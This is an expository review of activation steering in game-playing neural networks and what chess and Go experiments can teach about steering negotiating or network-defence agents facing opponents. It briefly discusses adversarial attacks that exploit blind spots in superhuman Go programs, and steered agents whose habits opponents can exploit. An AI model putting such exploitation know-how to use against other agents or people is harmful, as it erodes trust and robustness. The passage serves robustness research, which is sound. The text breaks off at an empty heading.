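# Board games as a testbed for steering AI agents that face opponents

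## Steering, closed loops and opponents

Activation steering changes what a neural network does while it runs. A network passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. To steer the network, a researcher adds a second list of numbers, the steering vector, to the activations at some layer. The weights set during training don't change, so removing the vector restores the original network exactly. Most of the work concerns language models, where people use steering to make answers more truthful, for example, or to change how readily a model refuses a request. Researchers have also steered networks that play chess and Othello. These networks are convenient to study because the games have exact rules and undisputed winners, and strong opponents are free to download.

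The wider interest is in agents that bargain over a contract or defend a computer network. Such an agent faces a counterparty, which is another agent with its own aims that responds to what the first one does. A change that looks like an improvement when someone examines the agent alone may not look like one once the counterparty responds. A chess opponent is also a counterparty, and is much easier to study. How far results from chess carry over to bargaining and network defense is an open question, and the answer depends a good deal on what the chess experiments measured.

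### Adding a vector to the activations

Let $h$ stand for the activations at the chosen layer. Steering replaces them with

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$, the steering strength, is the factor that multiplies it. The later layers compute with $h'$ just as they would have computed with $h$. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives back the unsteered network, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the other way. There are two ways to get $\alpha$ wrong, which Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, label under-steering (the wanted behaviour never appears) and over-steering (the output stops making sense).

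That leaves the question of where $v$ comes from. One common recipe needs two piles of examples, one that shows the wanted property and one that lacks it. The researcher runs the network on every example, records $h$ each time, averages within each pile and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h(x_i^+) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h(x_j^-)$$

Subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, ideally leaving only the property. If the sets also differ in some other way, the vector includes that difference too. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), the earliest version used a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate"; averaging over many pairs came later and produced more robust vectors.

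The other recipe trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the property from the activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum $w \cdot h$ into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-w \cdot h})$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ until the probe separates the two piles as well as it can. The researcher then sets $v = w$. The two recipes can give different directions from the same examples, because the difference of means runs from the centre of one pile to the centre of the other, while the probe's weights follow the direction that best separates them. Some methods combine the two recipes. One in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses probes to decide where in the network to steer and a difference of means for the direction.

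Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, built both kinds of vector for playing skill in the same chess model, which makes the methods easy to compare. For the difference of means, he took the difference between the average activations at turns 25 to 35 in 2,000 games between strong players and in 2,000 between weak ones. For the probe, he trained a classifier to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 on the Elo scale (the standard chess rating), then subtracted its low-skill weights from its high-skill weights. An accurate probe shows only that the activations contain information about skill, so testing whether the network uses that information requires adding the vector and observing the play.

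Activation differences and probes can both fail to steer networks that choose actions, as *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) explains. Suppose two example games reach the same position, then one continues with an attacking move and the other with a quiet one. If the activations $h$ depend only on the current position, they are identical in both games at the moment of choice, so their difference is $h - h = 0$ and a probe cannot tell them apart. Averaging in the later positions does produce a non-zero vector, but it describes the boards that followed each choice, and adding it need not make either choice more likely. (Karvonen's skill vector avoids this problem because his model reads the whole record of the game, which already contains traces of the players' strength before the next move.) *Policy Gradient Steering* instead computes, for each recorded move, the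 shift in $h$ that would make the move more probable, weights each shift by how well the game went afterwards, and averages the results.

Because vectors differ in length and in effect, $\alpha = 2$ for one and $\alpha = 2$ for another are not comparable doses. A better yardstick is the policy change, measured as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the move probabilities before and after steering:

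$$D_{KL} = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s) \, \log \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)}{\pi_\alpha(a \mid s)}$$

Here $\pi_0(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the unsteered agent plays move $a$ in position $s$, and $\pi_\alpha(a \mid s)$ is the same for the agent steered with strength $\alpha$. The sum is zero if steering changes nothing and grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. For small changes it is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 v^\top F v$, where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher matrix) records how sharply the move probabilities respond to shifts in $h$. So a researcher who wants a policy change of size $\varepsilon$ can solve for the strength directly, as Poupart and colleagues do:

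$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{v^\top F v}}$$

Comparing interventions at equal policy change matches them only by how much they alter the agent's choice of moves. Two vectors matched this way can affect the game's result very differently, for example if one shifts the agent between harmless opening moves and the other makes it miss a checkmate.

### How a chess or Go program picks its move

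The neural programs in this field mostly follow the design of AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Leela Chess Zero is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, and KataGo has much the same architecture for Go, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019).

A single network takes the position as input and produces two outputs. The policy head (or policy network) gives a probability for every legal move. The value head (or value network) estimates how the game will end; Silver and colleagues count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and train the head to predict the average result. Both heads use the output of a shared body, where most of the computation happens. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes a Leela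 network whose body has 15 layers and keeps 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, so the activations $h$ at one layer are a table of about 49,000 numbers.

Before choosing a move, the program uses the network to search through possible continuations. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly simulates sequences of moves from the current position. Each simulation favors moves that the policy head rates highly, that have turned out well so far, and that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search uses that estimate to update the values of the moves that led there. After a set number of visits to positions, called the search budget, the program plays the move with the most visits.

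The search also supplies the training data. The program plays against itself, the policy head learns to predict how the search distributed its visits, and the value head learns to predict who won. The policy head becomes a fast imitation of the search and can play decent chess on its own. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, who designed the transformer networks that Leela now uses, run the same network in three ways: playing the move that the policy head ranks highest, which needs one evaluation; trying each legal move and playing the one that the value head rates highest, which needs about twenty; or running the full engine with search.

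A steering vector added in the shared body alters both heads, so it can change both the moves the program proposes and its estimate of the outcome, whereas a vector added after the heads split alters only one of them. If the program searches with the steered network, the vector acts at every position the search evaluates, including those where it is the opponent's turn.

Some published work uses a different kind of player, Karvonen's small language model, which learned from the text of 16 million human games by predicting the next character. It has no value head and does no search, so its move is whatever it writes next. Stockfish, by contrast, relies on a very fast alpha-beta search. It has long been the strongest conventional chess engine and often serves as the opponent in experiments.

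### Three tests of a steered player

The easiest test to run is the single-position test. The researcher collects positions $s_1, \dots, s_N$, each with a known best move $a_i^*$, and checks what the steered network chooses. One version of the score is the average probability of the best move:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_\alpha(a_i^* \mid s_i)$$

Chess puzzles are well suited to testing steering, since each has one clearly winning move and thousands of positions take little computing time. But the positions come from a fixed list, so the steered player's move doesn't affect which position it faces next. Poupart and colleagues note that the probability of puzzle solutions measures tactical preference rather than playing strength. Puzzles with several moves have much the same limitation. Sandmann and colleagues count such a puzzle as solved if the network finds every move of the winning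 line (or delivers checkmate some other way), but the opponent's replies are scripted.

A closed-loop test lets the game run. The steered player moves, the opponent replies, and the player must choose again in a position that its own earlier choices helped to bring about. Let $\sigma$ be the opponent's strategy, a rule that gives the probability of each reply in each position, and write

$$V(\pi_\alpha, \sigma)$$

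for the steered agent's expected score, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, averaged over whatever randomness the two players use. The single-position score has no $\sigma$ in it at all. In a match against a fixed opponent, such as Stockfish at one setting, the researcher picks some $\sigma_0$ and measures $V(\pi_\alpha, \sigma_0)$. The effect of steering is then $V(\pi_\alpha, \sigma_0) - V(\pi_0, \sigma_0)$.

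A fixed opponent still responds to every move, and may play brilliantly, but the rule it uses to choose its moves never changes. The same trick will therefore work against it in game 500 as in game 1, and it will never adapt to a habit the steered agent has acquired. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart et al., 2020) states formally that once one player's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a single-agent problem for the other, with the opponent as part of the environment.

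The hardest test brings in an adaptive opponent, one that changes its strategy in the light of how the steered agent plays. Now the roles reverse. The agent's strategy $\pi_\alpha$ is what stays put, and the opponent looks for whatever does best against it. In the limit the agent's score falls to

$$\min_{\sigma} V(\pi_\alpha, \sigma)$$

The strategy that attains this minimum is a best response to $\pi_\alpha$. More generally, a best response is a strategy that scores highest against one fixed strategy of the other player; in chess, where my gain is your loss, scoring highest and holding the other side lowest come to the same thing. Since a minimum over all opponents can't exceed the score against any one of them,

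$$\min_{\sigma} V(\pi_\alpha, \sigma) \le V(\pi_\alpha, \sigma_0)$$

for every $\sigma_0$. A match against a fixed opponent therefore gives a ceiling on the worst case and no floor.

Rock, paper, scissors shows how much the effect of steering can depend on the opponent. A player who picks each option at random with equal probability scores zero on average against anybody. Suppose steering shifts this player towards rock, so that the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors become 0.54, 0.23 and 0.23. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the expected score rises from 0 to 0.54 − 0.23 = +0.31, so the steering appears to help. An opponent who notices the habit switches to paper, and the same steering vector and policy change then give an expected score of 0.23 − 0.54 = −0.31.

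Exploitability puts a number on that weakness. It compares the agent's score against a best response with $V^*$, the value of the game under optimal play by both sides:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_\alpha) = V^* - \min_{\sigma} V(\pi_\alpha, \sigma), \qquad V^* = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} V(\pi, \sigma)$$

In the example, $V^*$ is 0 and the steered player's exploitability is 0.31. Nobody has computed $V^*$ for playing White in chess, but if the agent plays each colour half the time, neither side has an advantage overall. $V^*$ is then 0, and the exploitability is the negative of the worst-case score.

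Computing the minimum is a bigger obstacle. Finding an exact best response requires searching the entire game tree, and Timbers and colleagues estimate that Go has roughly $10^{170}$ decision points. Researchers can instead train an opponent specifically against the frozen agent and measure how well it does. That opponent may miss the best exploit, so the result is a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is.

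The same paper also describes a conceptual problem with using exploitability as a measure. A strong chess program that loses to one obscure line of play and a program that resigns on move one are equally exploitable, because a best response beats both every time. If the unsteered program already has such a weakness, steering can't raise its exploitability, however much damage it does. It is more informative to compare how much training an opponent needs before it starts to beat the program with and without the steering vector.

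### Hidden information and shared interests

The discussion so far has relied on two properties of chess. Chess has perfect information, meaning that every player sees the whole state, and it is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two-player poker is also zero-sum, but it hides each player's cards from the other. Bargaining usually hides what each side would settle for, and it is not zero-sum because both sides can gain from a deal. Network defence hides much of what the attacker and defender are doing, and it is at best roughly zero-sum because a break-in can harm the defender far more than it benefits the attacker.

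In a game with hidden information, the player doesn't know the full position, so a strategy has to be a rule about what the player has seen so far. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) adds that past actions can leak private information. An opponent can therefore use a steered agent's habits to infer what the agent knows, as well as to beat it.

The third test changes when the game is not zero-sum. A buyer who responds optimally to a steered seller maximises the buyer's own profit, $U(\pi_\alpha, \sigma)$, so the test should score the seller by $V(\pi_\alpha, \sigma')$, where $\sigma'$ is the strategy that maximises $U$. A buyer who minimised $V$ instead might wreck a deal that would have profited both sides. The guarantees are also weaker. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent with zero exploitability will do no worse than $V^*$ on average against any opponent, but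 Schmid and colleagues warn that the corresponding theory is less meaningful outside that setting.

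## Three views of what board games can teach

People who work on game-playing programs and strategic agents disagree about how much results from chess or Go can teach us about agents that bargain over contracts or defend networks. Some think board games are a good model system, as fruit flies are for geneticists. Others are more sceptical and give weight only to failures. They wouldn't trust a method anywhere else if it failed at Go, but they think success at Go proves little. A third group thinks chess and Go are the wrong games to study. These arguments come from work on interpretability, robustness and cooperation. Hardly anyone has made them about activation steering, so applying them to it takes an extra step.

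### Board games as a model system

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) ask whether neural networks learn to reason ahead or rely on heuristics. They call chess "a good compromise between realism and practicality". It is practical because people have been writing chess engines by hand for decades, so researchers know what kind of reasoning to look for. It is realistic because Leela's developers trained its network to win, not to serve the experiment, and the network plays very well even without search.

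Monroe and colleagues also call chess a well-suited model system, in their case for building AI that is both strong and intelligible to people, because modern engines far outplay humans and remain opaque even to experts. Neither paper claims that steering a chess network would show how to steer an AI negotiator. The argument for that has to draw on several works, and it rests on four advantages of board games.

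Strength is measurable. The Elo system converts a rating difference $d$ into an expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A steering vector that adds 20 Elo points should raise the expected score against an equal opponent from 0.5 to about 0.529. The result of one game has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so around 1,200 games would put that gain two standard errors above zero. A small network can play that many games with little compute. Running 1,200 comparable contract negotiations would take far more, and the researchers would first have to agree on what counts as a good contract. In *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, which announced new games for a Google DeepMind and Kaggle benchmark, Kelly (2026) describes games as an "objective proving ground" and as controlled sandboxes for testing the safety of agents.

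Researchers can also check whether moves are correct. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles with one winning move each, removed those that a weaker network could solve, and kept only those that Leela got right, which left 22,500. This filtering required knowing the answers. Researchers can also use the rules of chess to check their interpretations of what happens inside the network. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) break Leela's computation into features, patterns of activity that each seem to stand for one thing. If a feature appears to mark the squares a bishop can reach, they write that as a rule and count how often the feature and the rule agree. A steering vector that supposedly promotes bishop moves could be checked the same way, but it is much harder to write a rule for a behavior like "makes reasonable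 concessions".

Engine evaluations of chess moves are not always certain, because chess remains unsolved. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) accepts them only as a robust heuristic. A forced checkmate is certain, but an evaluation that rates one quiet move slightly above another is less so, and a vector that changes a player's style will often affect choices between such moves.

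The networks are strong, several are free to download and modify, and some learned without human examples. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) calls AlphaZero an "ideal independent test" of interpretability findings because a human chess concept found in a network that never saw a human game wasn't copied from people. This argument doesn't apply to models that learned from human games, such as Karvonen's and the Maia networks that Poupart and colleagues steer. The Maia networks predict the moves of players at a given rating.

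Finally, chess provides a real opponent. Stockfish plays to win, and a researcher who wants a tougher opponent can train one. But only experiments that use whole games have this advantage, since chess puzzles have checkable answers but no opponent. Poupart and colleagues used chess puzzles to study how steering vectors combine, then turned to simulated football to study agents whose behaviour might depend on their "strategic context".

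### Why failures might transfer and successes might not

The sceptical view starts from the same advantages. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, chose Go because it looked like an easy place to build an agent that nobody can reliably trick. Go programs play far better than people, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and the game is zero-sum, so ordinary strength and resistance to attack shouldn't conflict. They conclude that if robustness is out of reach even in Go, it will probably be harder still to achieve in open-ended applications.

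That is half of the failures-only view. The other half is that success in Go would prove little, but the same paper says that solving robustness in Go would give a "natural starting point" for robust AI more broadly. The full view is therefore a construction that combines the argument from failure with a doubt about successes that follows from the same premise.

The logic is easy to write down. Let $W_G$ mean that a method works in Go and $W_R$ that it works in some real setting, such as bargaining. If the real setting is at least as hard for the method, then working there implies working in Go, and

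$$(W_R \Rightarrow W_G) \quad \text{is equivalent to} \quad (\neg W_G \Rightarrow \neg W_R)$$

So a method that fails in Go will also fail in the real setting, but success in Go doesn't show whether the method will work there. The reasoning is valid, but its premise is very demanding, because the real setting must be at least as hard as Go in every respect that matters to the method, not just harder overall.

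A steering method that fails in an easy setting won't necessarily fail in a harder one, because the cause of the failure may be absent there. Poupart and colleagues found that steering with activation differences fails in a tiny grid with two routes to a goal, because the agent's activations are identical before it takes either route. Bargaining is a far harder task, but a language model that reads the whole conversation will usually have different activations in two negotiations, even if both have reached the same offer.

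A failure in Go thus transfers only if its cause is also present in the other setting. The causes of the failures that attacks on Go programs exploit are only partly known. One attack exploits the rule against repeating a board position, and contract negotiations have no such rule. Most of the others exploit a shared blind spot. Tseng and colleagues ruled out the convolutional network design as its cause, which leaves AlphaZero-style self-play training or deep learning in general. If the cause is self-play, a negotiating agent trained on human text may not have the problem, though it might if it then practised against copies of itself. If the cause is deep learning, any agent built on a neural network could have the problem.

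Go is also harder than bargaining in some respects. The attacker in these experiments can query the frozen network on any position, any number of times. A supplier who haggles with a purchasing agent twice a year can't do that, unless the supplier has access to the same model. A Go opponent also gains from every mistake the program makes, whereas a supplier may lose a sale if the purchasing agent bargains badly.

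A narrower version of the sceptical argument is still useful: failures can refute general claims whatever their cause. The beaten Go programs count against the claim that superhuman ability brings robustness, whether or not the same trick would work on a negotiator. But successes can refute general claims too. If a steered agent played chess well game after game, that would disprove the claim that steering always ruins an agent over a long series of decisions. For robustness in particular, failures do deserve more weight, because an attack that works can be repeated, while finding no attack may only mean that people didn't look hard enough.

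The Go defences changed the programs' training or architecture. None of them added a vector to the activations, so they also don't test steering directly.

### The wrong games

John von Neumann may have given the oldest statement of the third position. The mathematician Jacob Bronowski remembered him saying in a wartime taxi, "Chess is not a game. Chess is a well-defined form of computation." By this account, real games involve bluffing and guessing what the other person expects you to do. Today in Science History's *Bluff Quotes*, which reproduces the passage from Bronowski's *The Ascent of Man*, notes that the words are presumably not verbatim.

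Modern writers tend to raise one part of the objection at a time. Kelly's concern is that chess gives players perfect information, which is why the benchmark added poker and Werewolf, a game in which players talk to one another and some of them must lie. DeepMind (2022) made a related point about its own methods, saying that the approach behind AlphaZero is "not easily transferred" to Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identity of their pieces. Hidden information gives an agent more to work out. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) write in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that a negotiator needs accurate beliefs about things it can't observe, such as its opponent's strategy.

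Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, object to the zero-sum payoffs instead. They count 144 distinct games in which two players have two options each and rank the outcomes from best to worst, and in the overwhelming majority the players share some interest. Adding a third player almost always creates a chance for two of them to cooperate, if only against the third. Pure conflict is therefore rare among possible games, and they think it is rare in the real world too. They suggest that researchers favoured two-player zero-sum games because they are mathematically convenient, with solutions that a computer can find efficiently and that guarantee a minimum score. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests another reason, which is that having a clear winner and loser makes such games more exciting.

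When players share some interests, steering one of them can leave both worse off, which no steering vector can do in a zero-sum game such as chess. Suppose a seller with no costs names one price, and the most the buyer will pay is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. At a price of 50, the seller earns 25 on average and the buyer gains 12.5. If steering makes the seller tougher, so that it asks for 70, the averages fall to 21 and 4.5 because more deals fall through.

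The rules also differ. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) examines Agent2Agent, a standard that lets AI agents from different companies exchange messages and delegate tasks. The standard governs how messages travel, but it doesn't ensure that the resulting deal is efficient or that an agent can't gain by misrepresenting what an item is worth to it. A computer intruder is even less constrained, since much of the job is finding moves the defender didn't know were possible.

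No critic in this group makes the whole case, and their objections don't all favour the same replacement. Two-player poker answers Kelly's objection but not that of Dafoe and colleagues, because it is zero-sum. Dafoe and colleagues also concede that an algorithm developed for poker later improved play in games with mixed interests. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2020) accepts two-player zero-sum games as a reasonable mathematical starting point, but warns that a research programme built on them may miss important social abilities.

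The warning is about what agents can learn from such games, not whether a vector added to a network's activations behaves differently in them. Chess never requires an agent to build trust, so an agent won't learn to do so there. But a small shift in its move probabilities might still compound over forty moves, much as a small shift in its offers would over forty rounds of bargaining.

### Where the views part

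People can use board games to test whether such changes do compound. A steered player may drift further from its usual play with every move, or it may keep reaching positions in which the steering makes no difference. If chess is a good model system, we should be able to learn something about other long interactions from the pattern. A critic will point out that each chess game starts afresh, unlike a business relationship, in which earlier dealings affect later ones.

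Everyone can agree that a steered habit may become a weakness, but they disagree about who would exploit it. On the failures-only view, it is prudent to assume that some counterparty will. Those who think chess is the wrong game can answer that a trading partner has less reason than a chess opponent to do damage, but they also have to admit that a trading partner has more ways to do it because it can talk.

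When a chess program searches ahead, the search might correct a steered preference, or might reinforce it because the steered network also evaluates the positions that the search reaches. Which of these happens matters outside chess only to the extent that other agents deliberate in a similar way. A language model that reasons in text before it makes an offer isn't running a tree search, and people disagree about how similar the two processes are.

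Chess and Go can't settle the remaining points, because they involve neither hidden information nor shared interests. When information is hidden, the main question is whether steering an agent also disturbs its beliefs about what it can't see, or gives away what it knows. Poker could help answer this. When players share interests, performance against the most hostile possible opponent may be the wrong measure, since a steered negotiator that fails against that opponent may still do well with every partner it is likely to meet.

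Open rules are the biggest problem for the model-system view. The worst a steered chess network can do is choose a bad legal move. An agent that writes messages and runs commands can promise something it has no authority to promise, or take a step nobody thought to forbid. If steering does most of its harm through such actions, even careful board-game experiments will not reveal that harm.

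## What interventions inside game-playing networks have changed

Researchers have been editing the activations of game-playing networks since at least 2022. The first experiments tested whether a network trained only on lists of moves kept track of the board, and they scored it on whether its next move was legal, not on whether it won. Few later experiments have measured how well a steered network plays, and even fewer have had it play a whole game.

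### Editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board, yet its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Probes could recover the board from its activations by classifying each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20%, but probes with one hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%.

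To find out whether the network used this information, they changed it. Suppose e6 holds a white disc and the experimenter wants the network to carry on as if the disc were black. Call the altered board $B'$, and let $\mathcal{L}(p(x), B')$ be the probe's error if $B'$ were the true board. The edit moves the activations $x$ a small step at a time in the direction that reduces this error:

$$x' = x - \alpha \, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

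This method is related to activation steering, but it computes a new shift for every position instead of adding one stored vector. A single edit didn't last. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit at each later layer until the network stopped reversing it.

The researchers edited the network's internal board in 2,000 individual positions, half of which could never arise in legal play. If the altered board allowed $N$ moves, they took the network's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves included plus the legal ones left out. With the edit, the count averaged 0.12 for reachable positions and 0.06 for unreachable ones. Without it, the averages were 2.68 and 2.59. So the network uses its internal board to predict legal moves. The experiment couldn't measure any effect on playing strength, because the network was trained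 on random moves and had no strategy.

Karvonen applied a simpler version of the method to chess. Other researchers had found that linear probes work on Othello-GPT if the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. With linear probes, an edit is just vector addition. Karvonen looked at which piece his model was about to move, subtracted the vector for that piece on that square, and checked whether the next moves were legal on a board without the piece. In 5,000 positions, the share of legal moves rose from about 41% to 92% for his larger model. The edit also made the model's representation of the other pawns less clear. This was another test of legality in single positions, and an error rate of about one illegal move in twelve is too high for playing full games.

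### The skill vector

Karvonen's other experiment was a closed-loop test in which the model played whole games against a fixed opponent, Stockfish 16 at its lowest level, which he rates at roughly 1300 Elo. He added the skill vector, built from the difference between strong and weak players' games, at every point in the game record. Games began from the normal starting position in half of the conditions and after 20 random moves in the other half. Each figure below is a percentage win rate over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

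| Model and start | No steering | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

Converted to Elo, the larger model's results show a gain of about 23 points from adding the vector in games from the normal start, and a loss of about 490 from subtracting it. In games from random starts, adding the vector raised the model's Elo by about 230 points.

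The small gain from the normal start is about three standard errors above zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But Karvonen tried various layers and strengths and reports the best results he found, which tends to overstate the vector's effect a little. The other gains are too large for that to matter much. Because the model can read only 1,023 characters, he also stopped games at 90 turns and used Stockfish's evaluation to decide the result.

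One explanation for why the vector helped so much more after random moves is that the unsteered model was imitating bad players. The model was trained to predict how a game continues, and a game that opens with 20 random moves looks like beginners' play. Karvonen checked this with his skill probe, which classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. On this explanation, the vector overrode the model's estimate of the players' skill without teaching it any chess. That estimate was already higher from the normal start, so the vector had much less to correct.

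In his blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen reports that adding a single vector restored only about half of the performance the model lost when games had a random start. He couldn't tell whether the remaining loss occurred because the model is worse at strange positions or because adding a single vector is a crude intervention.

The experiment is the best evidence so far that steering can improve results over whole board games. The gain was ten times larger in one condition than in the other, so testing a vector in a single kind of situation could give a badly wrong estimate of its effect. A language model that takes over a negotiation somebody else has bungled could be in a similar position to the chess model after a random start, if it also continues in the style of what came before. Nobody has tested this. The experiment's opponent, Stockfish at level 0, was both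 weak and fixed.

### How much to add

Karvonen found that a constant steering strength worked at every stage of the game, but the right strength for board edits varied. When he searched for a suitable strength for each move, he could get legal moves about 98% of the time, compared with 92% for a single setting.

Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, looked for a pattern in that variation. They trained another chess language model, with 12 layers, and deleted the piece it was about to move at each of the first 25 moves of 500 games. They tried 41 strengths between 0 and 2 and recorded how much probability the edited network gave to moves that were legal without the piece. The best strength at move $x$ was close to

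$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7\,e^{-x}$$

which gives 0.56 at the first move, 0.39 at the second and practically 0.3 from the fifth onwards. At suitable strengths, legal moves received about 92% of the probability.

The range of strengths that worked also narrowed as the game went on, which may be the more important result for anyone who wants to steer a whole game. A strength well within the working range in the opening could be ruinous by move 20. Davis and Sukthankar conjecture that activations carry finer distinctions later in the game and that a large edit overwrites them. They took their positions from existing games and never let the edited network play on, so this too is a single-position test. A formula in $x$ is also the simplest way to vary the strength. Feedback controllers, which adjust it according to how the network is behaving, are more flexible.

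At any one position there is the further question of what happens when the strength changes. Lin and colleagues studied this in a Leela network that plays at grandmaster level without search. They steered single features, adding

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \, a \, w$$

where $w$ is the feature's direction and $a$ is how active the feature already is in the position. Setting $\alpha = -1$ removes the feature and $\alpha = 1$ doubles it. They took 100 positions, picked 10 features in each, varied $\alpha$ from −2 to 2 and recorded the probability of the network's top move. The correlation between $\alpha$ and that probability averaged 0.96 in absolute value, so the effect was nearly linear for most features.

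If probabilities change in proportion to the steering strength $\alpha$, the policy change (KL divergence) grows roughly with $\alpha^2$, so researchers can choose a strength in advance. The finding therefore helps them compare vectors at equal doses. It doesn't mean that the effects are small, because a correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line, not how steep the line is.

In one example from Lin and colleagues, White could deliver checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. Removing a single feature that registers White's pawn on g2 raised the checkmate to 90.6% and cut the pawn capture to 1.2%. Deleting the pawn from the board had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues attribute the result to the network giving too much weight to defence, and they confirmed parts of that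 explanation by steering other features.

Elsewhere in the same position, several features, including three in different layers, carried the information that a bishop covered h7, the square where the queen would land. Cutting the link from the bishop's square to h7 in those three features lowered the probability of checkmate only from 28.8% to 23.4%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%. The two interventions differ in kind as well as size, so the results don't show the effect of strengthening a single intervention. But they suggest that a modest intervention can appear to have little effect because most of the information still gets through by other routes.

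These results all come from single positions. A 60-percentage-point change in a move's probability matters a great deal if the move is checkmate, but hardly at all if the choice is between two equally good developing moves.

### Policy Gradient Steering on a small grid

The July 2026 paper by Poupart and colleagues is the most direct attempt to steer agents that choose actions. It covers a small grid, chess puzzles and simulated football, with a different test in each.

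On the grid, an agent starts on the left and must reach a goal on the right by going above or below a blocked square between them. Both routes take at least four steps. The network learned only to reach the goal, and the researchers then tried to make it prefer one route. The test is closed-loop because each step determines where the agent stands next, but it has no opponent.

Steering with a difference of means fails here because the activations at the moment of choice are the same for both routes. Let $o_0$ be the starting square and $h_0$ the activations there. Take one trip by each route, with $T$ squares each, and write $o_t^+$ and $o_t^-$ for the squares visited at time $t$ on the top and bottom routes. The difference of means is

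$$v = \frac{1}{T}\Big[\underbrace{(h_0 - h_0)}_{=\,0} + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(h(o_t^+) - h(o_t^-)\big)\Big]$$

Only the later squares contribute. Now add $\alpha v$ to the activations at the start. To a first approximation, the log-odds of going up instead of down change by

$$\alpha \, v \cdot g, \qquad g = \nabla_h \log \frac{\pi(\text{up} \mid o_0)}{\pi(\text{down} \mid o_0)}$$

Nothing in the construction of $v$ relates it to $g$, so the product may be positive, negative or close to zero.

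Policy Gradient Steering differentiates the probability of the action instead. If the top route earns +1 and the bottom route −1, the starting square contributes

$$\nabla_h \log \pi(\text{up} \mid o_0) - \nabla_h \log \pi(\text{down} \mid o_0) = g$$

Adding $\alpha g$ changes the log-odds by $\alpha \lVert g \rVert^2$, which is positive unless $g$ is zero. The complete vector also averages in gradients from later squares, which can increase or reduce this change, so the algebra shows why the method should work but doesn't guarantee that it will.

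The measured route probabilities are consistent with the argument. Each method learned from the same trips, taken by the unsteered agent. COAST and K-Steer are more elaborate but also start from the contrast between the two sets of activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it isn't steering, but it shows what is possible.

| Method | Top route, when steered to the top | Bottom route, when steered to the bottom |
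|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.43 | 0.57 |
| Random vector | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Difference of means | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| COAST | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| K-Steer | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Policy Gradient Steering | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Steering with the difference of means did slightly worse than no steering in both directions. Policy Gradient Steering still scored 0.82 and 0.83 when given only one example trip per route.

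However, the method also made the agent slightly slower to reach the goal, because it adds the same vector on every square, including squares where going up doesn't help. With the vector learned from two example trips, the probability of going up at the start rose from 0.42 to 0.73, as intended. But in the top right corner, with the goal directly below, the probability of going down fell from 0.93 to 0.75, and the probability of trying to go further up, off the edge of the grid, rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The average trip grew from 4.36 steps to 4.51. Testing only the starting square would not have revealed this problem. The delay is trivial on an empty grid, but an opponent might have made it more harmful.

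### Forks, pins and skewers

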